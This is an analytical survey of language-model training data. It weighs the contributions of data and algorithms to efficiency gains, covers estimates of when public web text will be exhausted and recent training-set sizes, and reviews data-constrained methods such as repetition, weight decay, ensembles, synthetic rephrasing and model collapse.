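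Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found a much larger role for algorithms. Ho and colleagues' rate implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency from 2012 to 2023, and Gundlach's team tried to account for it by retraining small models with and without the main inventions. Most of the inventions saved little compute. The exception was the switch to transformers from LSTMs, the earlier standard design, and its benefit grew with the amount of compute used. When the results are extrapolated to the amount of compute used in 2023, the inventions they studied explain a 3,360-fold gain, including a factor of 352 from the transformer alone. They estimated that better data contributed at most a threefold gain, but called that figure highly uncertain and left it out of the total. The unexplained remainder is a factor of about 6.5, so better data could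 not explain most of the gain.

Their extrapolation from small experiments covers about five powers of ten, which makes the result less certain. The two positions also conflict less than they seem to, partly because they cover different periods. The transformer arrived before GPT-2, while Millidge was writing about the past three years. Ho and colleagues also scored models on predicting Wikipedia and newspaper text, and carefully chosen training data probably helps less with that than with exam questions.

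### Patel and Han's grid of recipes and text collections

Millidge proposed settling the matter by training an old and a new model recipe (the network's design and training method) on both old and new data, with the same compute each time. In September 2026 Patel and Jerry Han ran a larger version of this experiment. For every year from 2019 to 2025, they picked one published recipe and one public text collection. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The collections run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, whose makers trained a program to pick out the pages that improve a model most.

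Patel and Han trained combinations of these from scratch at five budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. For each combination and budget, they looked for the best split between model size and amount of text. They also tuned the learning rate, which controls how strongly each batch of text changes the weights. They scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests made up mostly of multiple-choice questions, rather than on loss, because loss depends on which text a model has trained on.

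At the largest budget, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text had the same effect as using 12.0 times the compute, while replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 recipe had the same effect as using 3.7 times. The experiment also covered all 49 pairings of recipe and text at about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, with one training run for each. In these runs, good text helped old and new recipes by about the same amount. Adding one effect for the recipe to one for the text explained 88% of the variation in scores, and the other 12% reflects interactions and noise.

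The compute gains from data and algorithms overlap, so they can't be cleanly separated. If they were fully independent, the 2025 pair would be about 44 times as efficient as the 2019 pair. Patel and Han measured a joint gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern among algorithms alone, where separate gains that should have multiplied to 21.7 came to 7.9 together. Any claim that, say, three quarters of the progress came from data therefore depends on how one divides the overlap.

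The experiment's largest budget was also tiny, at 10¹⁹ FLOP. DeepMind used nearly 60,000 times as much compute for Chinchilla. Strict filtering helps small models because they have little capacity, but a large model can absorb a lot of mediocre text and may do worse if filtering leaves so little that it must train on the same pages dozens of times. Many algorithms, by contrast, help large models more. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, combined three inventions that work at any scale and got a gain of about 3.5-fold on a small model. He estimates that inventions that need a lot of compute, such as the transformer, give gains of 10- to 50-fold or more. Patel and Han themselves think recipe research was valuable mainly because it made very large training runs possible, by keeping them stable and within memory. A test as small as theirs can't measure that benefit.

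The results also depend on the choice of test. The Pile, a collection that includes computer code, patents and legal opinions, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han explain that patents and code do little to help with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. The ranking might reverse on a programming test. Part of the 12-fold gain therefore comes from using text that better matches OLMES.

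Most of the improved datasets were selected from the same archive of web pages, Common Crawl. Their makers found better ways to extract and filter existing text rather than recording new experience. The experiment is therefore good evidence that data quality matters a great deal, but almost no evidence of how hard it would be to get new data. It also left out expert-written and synthetic data.

Steven Byrnes (2026) made a rough estimate before the experiment, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He considered nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 with $73 of computing instead of about $43,000. To explain the 600-fold saving, he guessed at 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 2.5-fold from tuning the software to the chips, 5-fold from better learning algorithms and 8-fold from better data. He said he was not an expert and checked little of this, but his last two guesses are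 not far from the experiment's 3.7 and 12.0.

Even with a bigger grid, researchers would have to decide what counts as data. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* argued that synthetic data belongs with algorithms because a better algorithm produces it, as in AlphaGo Zero's games against itself. The commenter added that reinforcement learning tasks were useless until someone invented a way to train on them. The Chinchilla result is similarly ambiguous. Gundlach and colleagues count it as a 3.7-fold algorithmic gain, but developers achieved it by training their models on more text.

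### Why followers catch up quickly

Patel also argues for data by pointing to competition between companies. He cites an Epoch AI finding that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. A follower can copy data by putting questions to a leader's public model and training on the answers, a method called distillation, but this doesn't let it copy the leader's settings and training tricks. Patel reasons that if those tricks were driving progress, followers would find it harder to catch up than they do.

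Distillation copies results regardless of what produced them. Suppose a leading developer improves its model's mathematics purely through a new training algorithm. A follower who trains on the model's better solutions will pick up part of the skill without learning the algorithm. Easy copying therefore shows that good answers are valuable training data, but not that data was what the leader needed.

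Followers also have other ways to close the gap. DeepSeek used about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model on restricted NVIDIA chips, while Meta used about 31 million on more powerful chips to train the largest Llama 3.1 model. Josephson attributes DeepSeek's efficiency to several algorithmic improvements, most of which work best at large scale.

Compute could explain much of the rest. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025 on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. For the best models, training compute accounted for 80–90% of performance. Differences between companies mattered more for small models, with some developers needing up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same score. On these figures, a company that is behind would reach the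 frontier mainly by buying more chips.

Even this result does not separate compute from data. Mertens and colleagues calculated training compute as six times parameters times tokens, so a company that trained its model on ten times the text appears in their figures to have used ten times the compute. Their company effect also combines private datasets, stronger models to learn from and engineering skill. If Patel is right, a follower with the leader's data and ordinary methods would do nearly as well as the leader, but one with the leader's methods and ordinary data would not. Testing this requires separating those factors.

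## Estimates of how much text exists and when it runs out

Developers who divide compute optimally between model size and training data need more text with every increase in compute. How long the internet can supply it depends on how much usable text people have published and how fast training sets grow. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated both for Epoch AI in *Will we run out of data?* (2022), which they revised heavily in 2024. In the revision, they expect that sometime between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028, a single training run will use all the public text that people have written.

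### How much public text there is

Nobody has a complete list of web pages, so Villalobos and colleagues estimated the number from Google's search results. They chose 100 words, ranging from common to rare, and measured the share of pages in a large sample that contained each word. If a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results for it, Google's index should hold about 250 billion pages. The estimates varied a lot from word to word. The median was 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

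The average page in Common Crawl contains about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. Multiplying the middle values gives:

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

The team then varied each figure over its plausible range, which gave a median of 510 trillion tokens and a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. As a check, they estimated that internet users have uploaded 3,100 trillion tokens of text over the years. That total includes posts and messages that search engines can't reach, so it is an upper limit for the indexed web.

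A lot of this text is spam, repeated menus and other material that makes a model worse or teaches it nothing. In one experiment that Villalobos and colleagues relied on, models did best when researchers kept only a tenth of the raw web text. The team assumed that, after removing duplicates, developers can use 10% to 40% of web text without losing much performance. They then multiplied the result by three to five, because a model can keep learning from the same text over several passes. With a fifth of the text and a fourfold gain from repetition, the effective stock is 510 trillion × 0.2 × 4, or about 400 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's summary of the revision gives a figure of about 300 trillion, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The number of distinct tokens behind either figure is about a quarter as large.

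### When training sets reach that size

Villalobos and colleagues fitted a trend to about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024 and found that training sets had grown 2.4-fold a year. The largest in 2024 held about 10 trillion tokens. If the trend continued, the largest training sets would be:

| Year | Trillion tokens |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 10 |
| 2025 | 24 |
| 2026 | 58 |
| 2027 | 140 |
| 2028 | 330 |
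| 2029 | 800 |

On this trend, demand passes 300 trillion tokens around the start of 2028. Demand grows so quickly that even a large error in the estimated stock changes the date very little. If the web held three times as much usable text, developers would reach the limit only about 15 months later. The web's growth matters even less, since the team expected it to add at most 10% a year to the stock.

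A developer can't use that much text without the compute to process it, so the team made a second projection from compute. Training takes 6 × N × D FLOP, and the Chinchilla rule sets D at 20 × N, so a compute budget of C calls for this much text:

D = √(20 × C ÷ 6)

A budget of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP is enough to train a model on about 400 trillion tokens, and Epoch AI expected a training run of that size in 2028. It gave the two projections equal weight and describes the resulting range of 2026 to 2032 as an 80% interval.

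### Why overtraining brings the date forward

These dates assume that developers want the most capable model their training budget can buy. But a company with millions of users also has to pay to run the model, and each token of output takes about 2 FLOP per parameter. Many developers therefore overtrain, which means training a small model on more text than is optimal so that it will be cheaper to run.

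The compute needed to run a model can easily justify training it on more data than the Chinchilla ratio recommends. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or 214 tokens per parameter, which is about 11 times the Chinchilla ratio. The training took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In early 2024 OpenAI was reportedly generating 100 billion words a day. A model of Llama 3's size producing that much text would use about as much compute in a year as Meta used to train it.

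Raising the ratio of tokens to parameters fivefold on a fixed compute budget multiplies the text needed by the square root of five, or about 2.2. At the historical growth rate, this brings the date when text runs out forward by about 11 months. Overtraining by a factor of 100 requires ten times the text and brings the date forward by more than two and a half years. Epoch AI itself projects that the stock will be fully used in 2027 with fivefold overtraining and in 2025 with hundredfold.

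### Why the first forecast was too early

In the 2022 version of the paper, Epoch AI predicted that developers would run out of high-quality text by 2024. It estimated the stock at about 10 trillion tokens, split roughly evenly between web pages and curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web text can train better models than curated collections. Epoch AI says this finding made its estimate of the high-quality stock five times as large, and that allowing for training on the same text more than once multiplied it by another two to five. Together these changes raise the estimate to 100 to 250 trillion tokens.

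The first version's forecast of demand was nearly right. Llama 3, which Meta released in April 2024, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than the first version's estimate of the entire stock, and this happened about when it had predicted. Its mistake was to exclude text that turned out to be usable. The estimate of the stock grew tenfold in two years because researchers learned to use that text, not because people had written that much more. The current estimate could also rise or fall as judgments about which text is usable change.

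The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the older estimate of about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text on the public internet, and describes training sets as approaching that limit. Several developers had already used two or three times as much, so the estimate is too low unless "high-quality" has a much narrower meaning in the report.

### Training sets since 2024

Epoch AI's list of training-set sizes runs to August 2025. For later models, the main figures come from Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) and DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The figure for Moonshot's model comes from the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025).

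| Model | Date | Trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3 | April 2024 | 15 |
| Alibaba's Qwen2.5 | September 2024 | 18 |
| Meta's Llama 4 | April 2025 | 30 |
| Alibaba's Qwen3 | April 2025 | 36 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 15.5 |
| Zhipu's GLM 4.5 | August 2025 | 23 |
| Microsoft's MAI-Base-1 | June 2026 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 |

The largest training sets doubled in size between September 2024 and April 2025, and no later set in the table is larger. The trend had implied training sets of 58 trillion tokens by 2026. Developers have therefore used text more slowly than Villalobos and colleagues projected, so the stock they estimated should last longer.

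Epoch AI's list gives 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which doesn't fit with the 23 trillion it gives for a smaller version released the same day. The larger figure looks like an estimate based on the model's total compute. If so, it may treat compute that OpenAI used for reinforcement learning as if it had been used for pretraining on text.

The companies with the strongest models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, don't publish the size of their training sets, so the levelling-off might not apply to them. Developers who release their models' weights usually give the size of the training data but seldom describe its contents. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documents for 41 releases against disclosure criteria and found that 37 met the criterion for the size of the training data, three met the criterion for its subjects and two met the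 criterion for its languages. Outsiders would therefore rarely be able to tell if a training set's contents changed completely while its size stayed the same.

Overtraining has become normal. Most large models now use only some of their parameters for each token, which makes the Chinchilla ratio a poor guide. Microsoft AI treats 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter as near the best split for its own design, but it trained MAI-Base-1 on about 860. DeepSeek trained the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash on about 2,500 tokens per active parameter, for a total of 32 trillion. It used only slightly more tokens for the Pro version, which has nearly four times as many active parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a collection of just over 32 trillion tokens, so the length of both runs may have depended on how much text DeepSeek had prepared.

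### Text runs out one kind at a time

Microsoft AI also published a breakdown of its training text, which shows where the supply is tight:

| Kind of text | Distinct tokens collected (trillions) | Tokens used in training (trillions) | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 7.4 | 16.4 | 2.22 |
| Science and engineering | 2.2 | 4.7 | 2.17 |
| Mathematics | 0.3 | 1.6 | 5.28 |
| Books and journals | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.65 |
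| PDF documents | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.53 |
| General web text | 8.1 | 4.5 | 0.55 |
| Other languages | 8.1 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| Total | 29.2 | 30.0 | 1.03 |

Microsoft left almost half of its general web text unused but trained on its mathematics text more than five times. It limited every dataset to eight passes, because further repetition brings little benefit and can lead a model to memorise the text. With the same mixture, Microsoft could have extended the run to only about 45 trillion tokens before the mathematics text reached eight passes on average. The code would have reached that limit at about 108 trillion. Changing the mixture would allow a longer run, but only by reducing the share of the text Microsoft had found most useful for mathematics.

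Four passes over Microsoft's 29.2 trillion distinct tokens would be equivalent to about 117 trillion, near the bottom of Epoch AI's estimated range of 100 to 1,000 trillion. Microsoft could draw on its own web crawler, Common Crawl and licensed collections. But it filtered strictly, removed text written by AI and left out sites that refused its crawler, so a less selective developer could collect more. Still, the text that one company can use may be well below Epoch AI's central estimate.

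### "Peak data" and the disappointing models of 2024 and 2025

Developers have worried about the limit for years. In 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated a 10% chance that a lack of data would halt scaling. In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a research conference that the field had reached "peak data" because there is only one internet, and that pre-training as developers knew it would end.

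In the same months, the press reported that the next generation of large models at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had improved less than expected. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, in February 2025, and many users found it only slightly better than cheaper models. This seemed to confirm that text was running out.

The training-set sizes don't support such a simple explanation. When Sutskever spoke, the largest set in the table above held 18 trillion tokens, and Alibaba doubled that within five months. The disappointment may have had other causes. Extra compute brought much larger gains in later training stages than in pre-training, and few companies had hardware with enough memory to run far bigger models at a reasonable price. Developers therefore had reason to spend their money on things other than pre-training even while plenty of text remained.

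Constantin (November 2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, reported that Stanford's long-running study of AI had found that scaling was hitting limits. Disclosed training sets stopped growing in April 2025, which fits that finding for text. But the best models of late 2026 are far more capable than those of April 2025.

Some of that improvement came from pre-training. Microsoft AI trained two successive models on 30 trillion tokens each. The newer one had about 50% more active parameters and a better selection of text, and it predicted unseen mathematics, science and code more accurately. The gain on mathematics was small, about 2% in bits per byte, but it required no increase in the total amount of text.

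### What makes the stock shrink or grow

Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask automated crawlers not to visit certain pages. In 2024, the Data Provenance Initiative, a group that audits training data, found that these files fully restricted about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used web collection, and over a quarter of the text from its most actively maintained sites. Most of these restrictions had appeared within a year. Compliance is voluntary, though Microsoft AI says its crawler obeys the files. Epoch AI's inventory may not reflect these restrictions, because a site can refuse AI crawlers and still appear in Google's index.

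**Licences and settlements.** In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle claims over roughly 500,000 pirated books, about $3,000 a book. Villalobos and colleagues examined a sample of books that averaged about 140,000 tokens each, which would make the settlement about two cents a token. At that rate, the 0.6 trillion tokens of books and journals in Microsoft's collection would cost about $13 billion. However, a piracy settlement is a poor guide to the price of a licence, and the judge had already ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train on books it had bought and scanned.

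**Languages.** According to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, and the Chinese government plans to build national datasets by 2028. That share of Epoch AI's 510 trillion tokens is under 7 trillion, before any filtering. Chinese developers have still built strong models, since a model can learn mathematics or programming from text in any language. In Microsoft's own comparison, DeepSeek-V4-Pro predicted unseen code, science and mathematics better than MAI-Base-1 did.

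**Private text.** Villalobos and colleagues estimated that social media holds about a quadrillion tokens and that messaging apps hold about the same. Adding both to the indexed web would delay the date when developers have used all the text by only about a year and a half. They doubted that developers would gain even that much time, because using private messages would seriously breach privacy, rival companies control the different collections, and much of the text is less useful for training than an ordinary web page.

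**Images and video.** The team counted an image, or a second of video, as about 30 tokens of text, and estimated that the world has 300 trillion tokens of images and 1,350 trillion of video. The video figure seems to contain an error. YouTube's users upload about a trillion seconds a year, so ten years of uploads at 30 tokens a second would be 300 trillion tokens for YouTube alone, but the paper gives 100 trillion. Correcting this would triple the video total, but at the projected growth in demand it would delay the date when the data runs out by only about 15 months.

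The value of 30 tokens is a rough compromise between estimates that range from three to several hundred. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that a frame of video carries less meaning than a paragraph, and that developers need new techniques for models to learn much from video. However, people can easily make more video, which is an advantage over text. If every camera sensor manufactured in 2020 had recorded for a year, they would have produced about 1,000 times all the video on the web.

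**Newly written text.** Paying people to write is too slow to change the total. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year. Their wages would come to hundreds of billions of dollars. Buying text makes sense when the kind needed is scarce, such as advanced mathematics, where a fraction of a trillion tokens would double Microsoft's supply.

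### Why progress can continue after the text is used up

The inventory gives a date after which training sets can no longer grow by adding public text. Whether models stop improving then depends on what else developers can do, and Villalobos and colleagues thought developers would probably find a way around the limit.

One option is to train a larger model on the same text. Under the Chinchilla law, the gain from this is at most equivalent to having about seven times as much text. When compute is split optimally between model size and text, it grows with the square of the text, so this limit is equivalent to about 50 times the compute. Villalobos and colleagues did the same kind of calculation for a stock of 300 trillion tokens and got a similar answer, a gain equivalent to up to 100 times the compute. Developers would have to use between 100 and 1,000 times as much compute to get it. The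 team estimated that progress could continue this way at a slowing pace for another three to six years before levelling off.

Epoch AI also expected developers to get more out of repeated and synthetic text, learn from other kinds of data, and find methods that need less data. It was confident partly because leading laboratories were spending far less on data than on compute, and it expected them to spend more on data than on compute if data became the scarcer of the two.

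Counting tokens also treats them all as equally useful. Microsoft AI found that the usefulness of a text can depend on how much training a model gets. It trained models on two mixtures, one with extra science and mathematics and the other about half code. In small models, the science-heavy mixture gave better results on a test of unseen scientific text. In models with 23 billion active parameters, the code-heavy mixture overtook it midway through a run of 20 trillion tokens. Microsoft thinks this happened because the science-heavy mixture relied on two good but repetitive sources, and the larger models soon learned what they could from them. A model can therefore stop learning anything new from a collection long before the developer runs out of tokens, and a small amount of varied text may be more useful than its size suggests.

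## Training experiments with a fixed amount of text

Running out of new text would matter less if developers could replace it with compute. Researchers test this by training models on a small, fixed collection of text with far more compute than usual. They then estimate how much text an ordinary training run would need to reach the same loss. If it would need twice as much, the new method has a data efficiency of 2.

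### How much repeated text is worth

The simplest way to use extra compute is to train on the same text again. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al.) compared models trained on the same total number of tokens, some with more unique text and others with less text repeated more often. In one set of runs, models with 4.2 billion parameters trained on 84 billion tokens. Repeated text was almost as good as new text for up to about four passes. Its value then declined, and in models that made 44 passes, the loss began to rise partway through training. These models were overfitting, which means they memorised their training documents and got worse at predicting new ones.

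Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured this decline more directly. Suppose a model makes four passes over a billion tokens and ends up as good as a model that read three billion tokens once. The three billion repeated tokens did the work of two billion new ones, so each was worth two-thirds of a new token. In general:

value of a repeated token = (U′ − U) / (D − U)

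U is the amount of unique text, D is the total number of training tokens, including repeats, and U′ is the amount of new text that would give the same loss in a single pass.

In models of 23 million to 361 million parameters, each token in a second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 new tokens. The average value of all repeated tokens fell to half that of a new token after four or five passes in models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. Developers now commonly overtrain their models, so if this pattern holds for much larger models, they may be able to repeat text more than the old rule of four passes suggests.

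However, a larger model can make fewer useful passes over the same text. With a billion unique tokens, Chai and Xiong's 127-million-parameter model reached its lowest loss after about 15 passes, and their 2-billion-parameter model after fewer than four. They found that the extra loss from repetition grows almost in proportion to (R − 1) × N / U, where R is the number of passes, N the number of parameters and U the number of unique tokens. When unique text grew in step with model size, the best number of passes over web text stayed near four. A developer who has run out of text can't add more as models grow, so repetition becomes less useful with each larger model.

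Computer code could be repeated fewer times than books before the repetition hurt performance. Training on the same portion of text several times in a row also did much more harm than returning to it later.

### Stronger regularisation and averaged models

Chai and Xiong trained without weight decay, a common way to limit overfitting. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, which makes it harder for a model to memorise its documents. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found that strong weight decay cuts the penalty for repetition by about 70%. But they also found that beyond some point more passes over the same text do harm, and the compute is better used on a larger model.

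Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model could get on 200 million tokens of web text with unlimited compute. They began with the standard method of repeating the text and making the model larger. Both eventually caused overfitting, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then tuned weight decay along with the number of passes and the learning rate. The best weight decay for their largest models was about 30 times the usual value, and with this tuning the loss kept falling as the models grew.

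The researchers improved results further with an ensemble: they trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions. Each model starts from different random weights and sees the text in a different order, so it may learn patterns that the others miss. Beyond a certain size, several smaller models did better than one large model with the same total number of parameters.

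| Method | Best loss, measured or projected | Data efficiency of the best system trained | Projected data efficiency with unlimited compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition and larger models | 3.75 | 1 | – |
| The same with strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.09 | 2.29 |
| Ensembles of large models | 3.17 | 3.75 | 5.17 |

The factors are improvements on a method that already repeats its text, so they come on top of the gain from repetition. But they require far more compute. The Chinchilla rule would pair 200 million tokens with a model of about 10 million parameters. The best ensemble had five members, each 140 times that size and trained for about 16 passes, which takes roughly 11,000 times as much compute as a single Chinchilla run. For a collection of 30 trillion tokens, the same multiple of a Chinchilla run's compute is about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. By Epoch AI's count, all the world's AI chips would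 need about three years at full rated speed to do that. A developer could instead train one large model with strong weight decay, which gives a smaller gain, a factor of about 2, for a tenth of the compute.

Running an ensemble also takes a lot of compute, because every member has to process every token. Kim and colleagues avoided most of this computation by training a single model on the original text plus text generated by eight models. The single model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

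The researchers repeated the comparison with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. The fitted curves for the three methods had nearly the same shape, which implies that the data-efficiency factors would stay about the same at any scale. This is weak support for a forecast about frontier models, because the researchers fitted each three-parameter curve to only four points, and for ensembles each point was itself an extrapolation. The largest disclosed training sets are also about 20,000 times the size of the study's largest.

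Their most striking gain in data efficiency came from further training a finished model on mathematics text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while one model trained on the full 73 billion averaged 39.2%. They describe this as a 17.5-fold gain. However, almost 40% of the improvement over an ordinary run on the 4 billion tokens came from using smaller batches, which updated the weights more often. The model trained on all the text kept its original settings and might also have improved with smaller batches.

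Other researchers have since improved these methods. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) lowered the loss further by also training models to predict text with random parts of the input hidden. Its experiments used at most 400 million unique tokens. In *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), Q Labs reached a data efficiency of 10 by training an ensemble of 1.8-billion-parameter models (18 billion parameters in total) on 100 million tokens. No comparable result exists for trillions of tokens.

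### Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining

Ordinary pre-training treats each document separately, although documents are often related. For instance, a research paper may describe a method that a program in another file carries out. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, used these relations to produce more text from a fixed collection:

1. They converted each document into a list of numbers that represents its content, and used these numbers to find pairs of similar documents.
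2. They took a model that had already trained on the collection and trained it further to write the second document of each pair when given the first.
3. They gave this model documents from the collection, had it write new ones, and trained a fresh model on the original and new documents together.

No stronger model supplied the new text, so any improvement had to come from better use of the original collection. The new documents were usually more than paraphrases. For example, the model used a page of tips on San Diego coffeehouses to write an essay about espresso machines and an article comparing the city's coffee with New York's.

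Yang's team tested this with 3-billion-parameter models. In the smaller experiment, every model trained on 200 billion tokens. The first trained on 10 billion unique tokens, repeated 20 times. The second trained on the same 10 billion tokens, repeated 12.5 times, plus 75 billion synthetic tokens used once. The third trained on 200 billion unique tokens to measure how much more real text would help. Average accuracy on six question-answering tests was 47.7% for the first model, 50.0% for the second and 53.2% for the third. Adding synthetic text therefore produced 42% of the gain from having 20 times as much unique text.

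A larger experiment used 50 billion unique tokens and a trillion training tokens. The share rose to 48% even though the improvement itself shrank from 2.3 percentage points to 0.8, because extra real text also helped less. For predicting unseen web pages, the synthetic text's share of the gain fell from about half to about a sixth. The comparison also leaves out the compute needed to write the synthetic documents. All the models used the same training settings, and a repeated-text model with the stronger weight decay that Kim's team recommends might have been harder to beat.

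The synthetic documents were also less accurate than the real ones. An automated check found factual errors in 15% of the synthetic documents in the smaller experiment and 9% in the larger one, compared with 2% of the real documents. The lower rate in the larger experiment suggests that a writer model trained on more text makes fewer factual errors.

### Rephrasing the same documents

Developers more often ask an existing model to rewrite each document, for example as an encyclopedia article, a tutorial or a list of questions and answers. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026), the same Stanford group rephrased 200 million tokens of web text and trained 300-million-parameter models on the original and the rewrites. With 32 rewrites of each document, data efficiency reached 1.48 and seemed to level off. Joining all the versions of a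 document into one long "megadoc" raised it to 1.64. Inserting passages into the original that explain how each part leads to the next worked best, at 1.80. These gains came on top of those from ensembles.

Meta's Llama 3.1 8B wrote the new passages and was trained on far more than 200 million tokens, so the smaller model may have been learning indirectly from Llama's training text. The group answered that a model five times the smaller one's size gained even more from the same rewrites, although it had less to learn from Llama. This makes indirect learning a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

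Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*. They started with 5 billion tokens of educational web pages and four model sizes, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters. For each size, they trained a rewriter of that size on these pages. They taught it to follow instructions using only a thousand documents rewritten by a stronger model. The rewriter then rewrote all the pages, and they trained a new model on the originals and the rewrites.

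They also counted the compute used for rewriting. Training a model with N parameters takes the usual 6N FLOP per token, and a rewriter of the same size uses another 2N to read a token and 2N to write one. A rewritten token therefore takes 10N in total, two-thirds more than a repeated one. At every model size, the best mixture with rewrites still reached a lower loss than the best run on repeated text alone. For the largest model, the best share of rewrites grew from 13% with enough compute for three passes to 71% with enough for 24. On question-answering tests, however, repetition alone remained better up to the equivalent of six passes.

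This is good evidence that a model can gain from rewriting its own training text. It doesn't show that rewriting beats a well-tuned ensemble. Roberts and colleagues also found that rewrites of text from DCLM, a different web collection, helped less.

### Synthetic text in larger training runs

Roberts's team also trained a 22-billion-parameter model, this time with plenty of real text and rewrites from SmolLM2, an existing small model. They had predicted from experiments with less compute that the best share of rewrites would rise from under 10% to 32% at this scale, partly because rewriting takes little compute compared with training a large model. Of the four shares they tried, 32% did best. The new model also predicted text better than SmolLM2 on 10 of 16 sources, with a tenth of the training compute, so the rewriter's ability was not an upper limit on the new model's.

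The rewrites made almost no difference on ordinary English web pages. About a third of the average improvement across sources came from computer code, which was scarce in the real pages but common in SmolLM2's training data. So a good part of the benefit here probably came from text that was in the rewriter's training data but not the new model's. A frontier developer can't count on this benefit, because no stronger model exists to supply the missing text.

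*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compared more than 1,000 models and also found that a mixture with about 30% rephrased text works well. With large amounts of training data, models trained on such mixtures reached a given loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone, although this doesn't count the compute used for rephrasing. Models trained only on rephrased text learned no faster than those trained only on web text.

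### Model collapse

If developers train models on text written by other models, errors could build up from one generation to the next, a process researchers call model collapse. A model leaves out some rare facts and expressions and gets others wrong, and a second model trained only on its output learns from text with those gaps and errors. After several rounds, the output can become repetitive or meaningless.

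The effect depends on whether the real data stay in the collection. Suppose someone estimates people's average height from 100 measurements, generates 100 artificial heights around that estimate, discards the real ones, and estimates again from the artificial ones, repeating this with new artificial heights each round. Each round adds a new random error of the same typical size. After G rounds, the variance of the estimate (its expected squared error) is G times what it was after the first.

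If the person keeps every earlier batch, the second batch is half of the total, the third is a third, and so on, so each batch moves the estimate less than the one before. The variance becomes 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … times the original, and this sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. That limit gives *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) its title. Artificial heights never improve the estimate in this example, but the error they add is limited.

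Experiments with trained models fit this account. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), the models' error levelled off when researchers added each generation's output to the earlier data. Some previous work had concluded that keeping the real data only delays collapse.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. Its mathematical analysis of simplified models finds that mixing in real data does not prevent harm unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero, and that the harm can be greater for larger models. But its illustrative comparison fixes the total at 500 examples, so each synthetic example replaces a real one. A developer who has already used all the real text can add synthetic text without removing any of it. The pessimistic result applies better to a future web where model output displaces human writing and crawlers can't tell them apart. *Position*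 (2025), a paper on how researchers use the term "model collapse", also treats the share of real data on the future internet as crucial.

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, a large comparison, found no degradation from training on rephrased text but found signs of collapse with model-generated, textbook-style text. Each rephrased page is based on a human-written one, which may limit errors. The study covered only one round of training on synthetic text, so it can't show what would happen after many.

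### Pre-training on cellular automata

A simple program can also generate training data without using human text. One such program is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that each hold one of a few symbols. At every step, the same rule gives each cell a new symbol based on its neighbours. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) used small neural networks with random weights as the rules. The researchers ran many automata, used a file-compression program to select the more complex histories, and turned each two-by-two block of cells into a token.

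To predict how a grid will change, a model has to work out the hidden rule from earlier steps. Lee's team hoped this would teach a general skill useful for language. They trained models on 164 million automaton tokens before any ordinary text and found that the models later predicted language up to 6% better and learned it up to 1.6 times faster. Starting with automata even worked better than starting with 1.6 billion tokens of real text.

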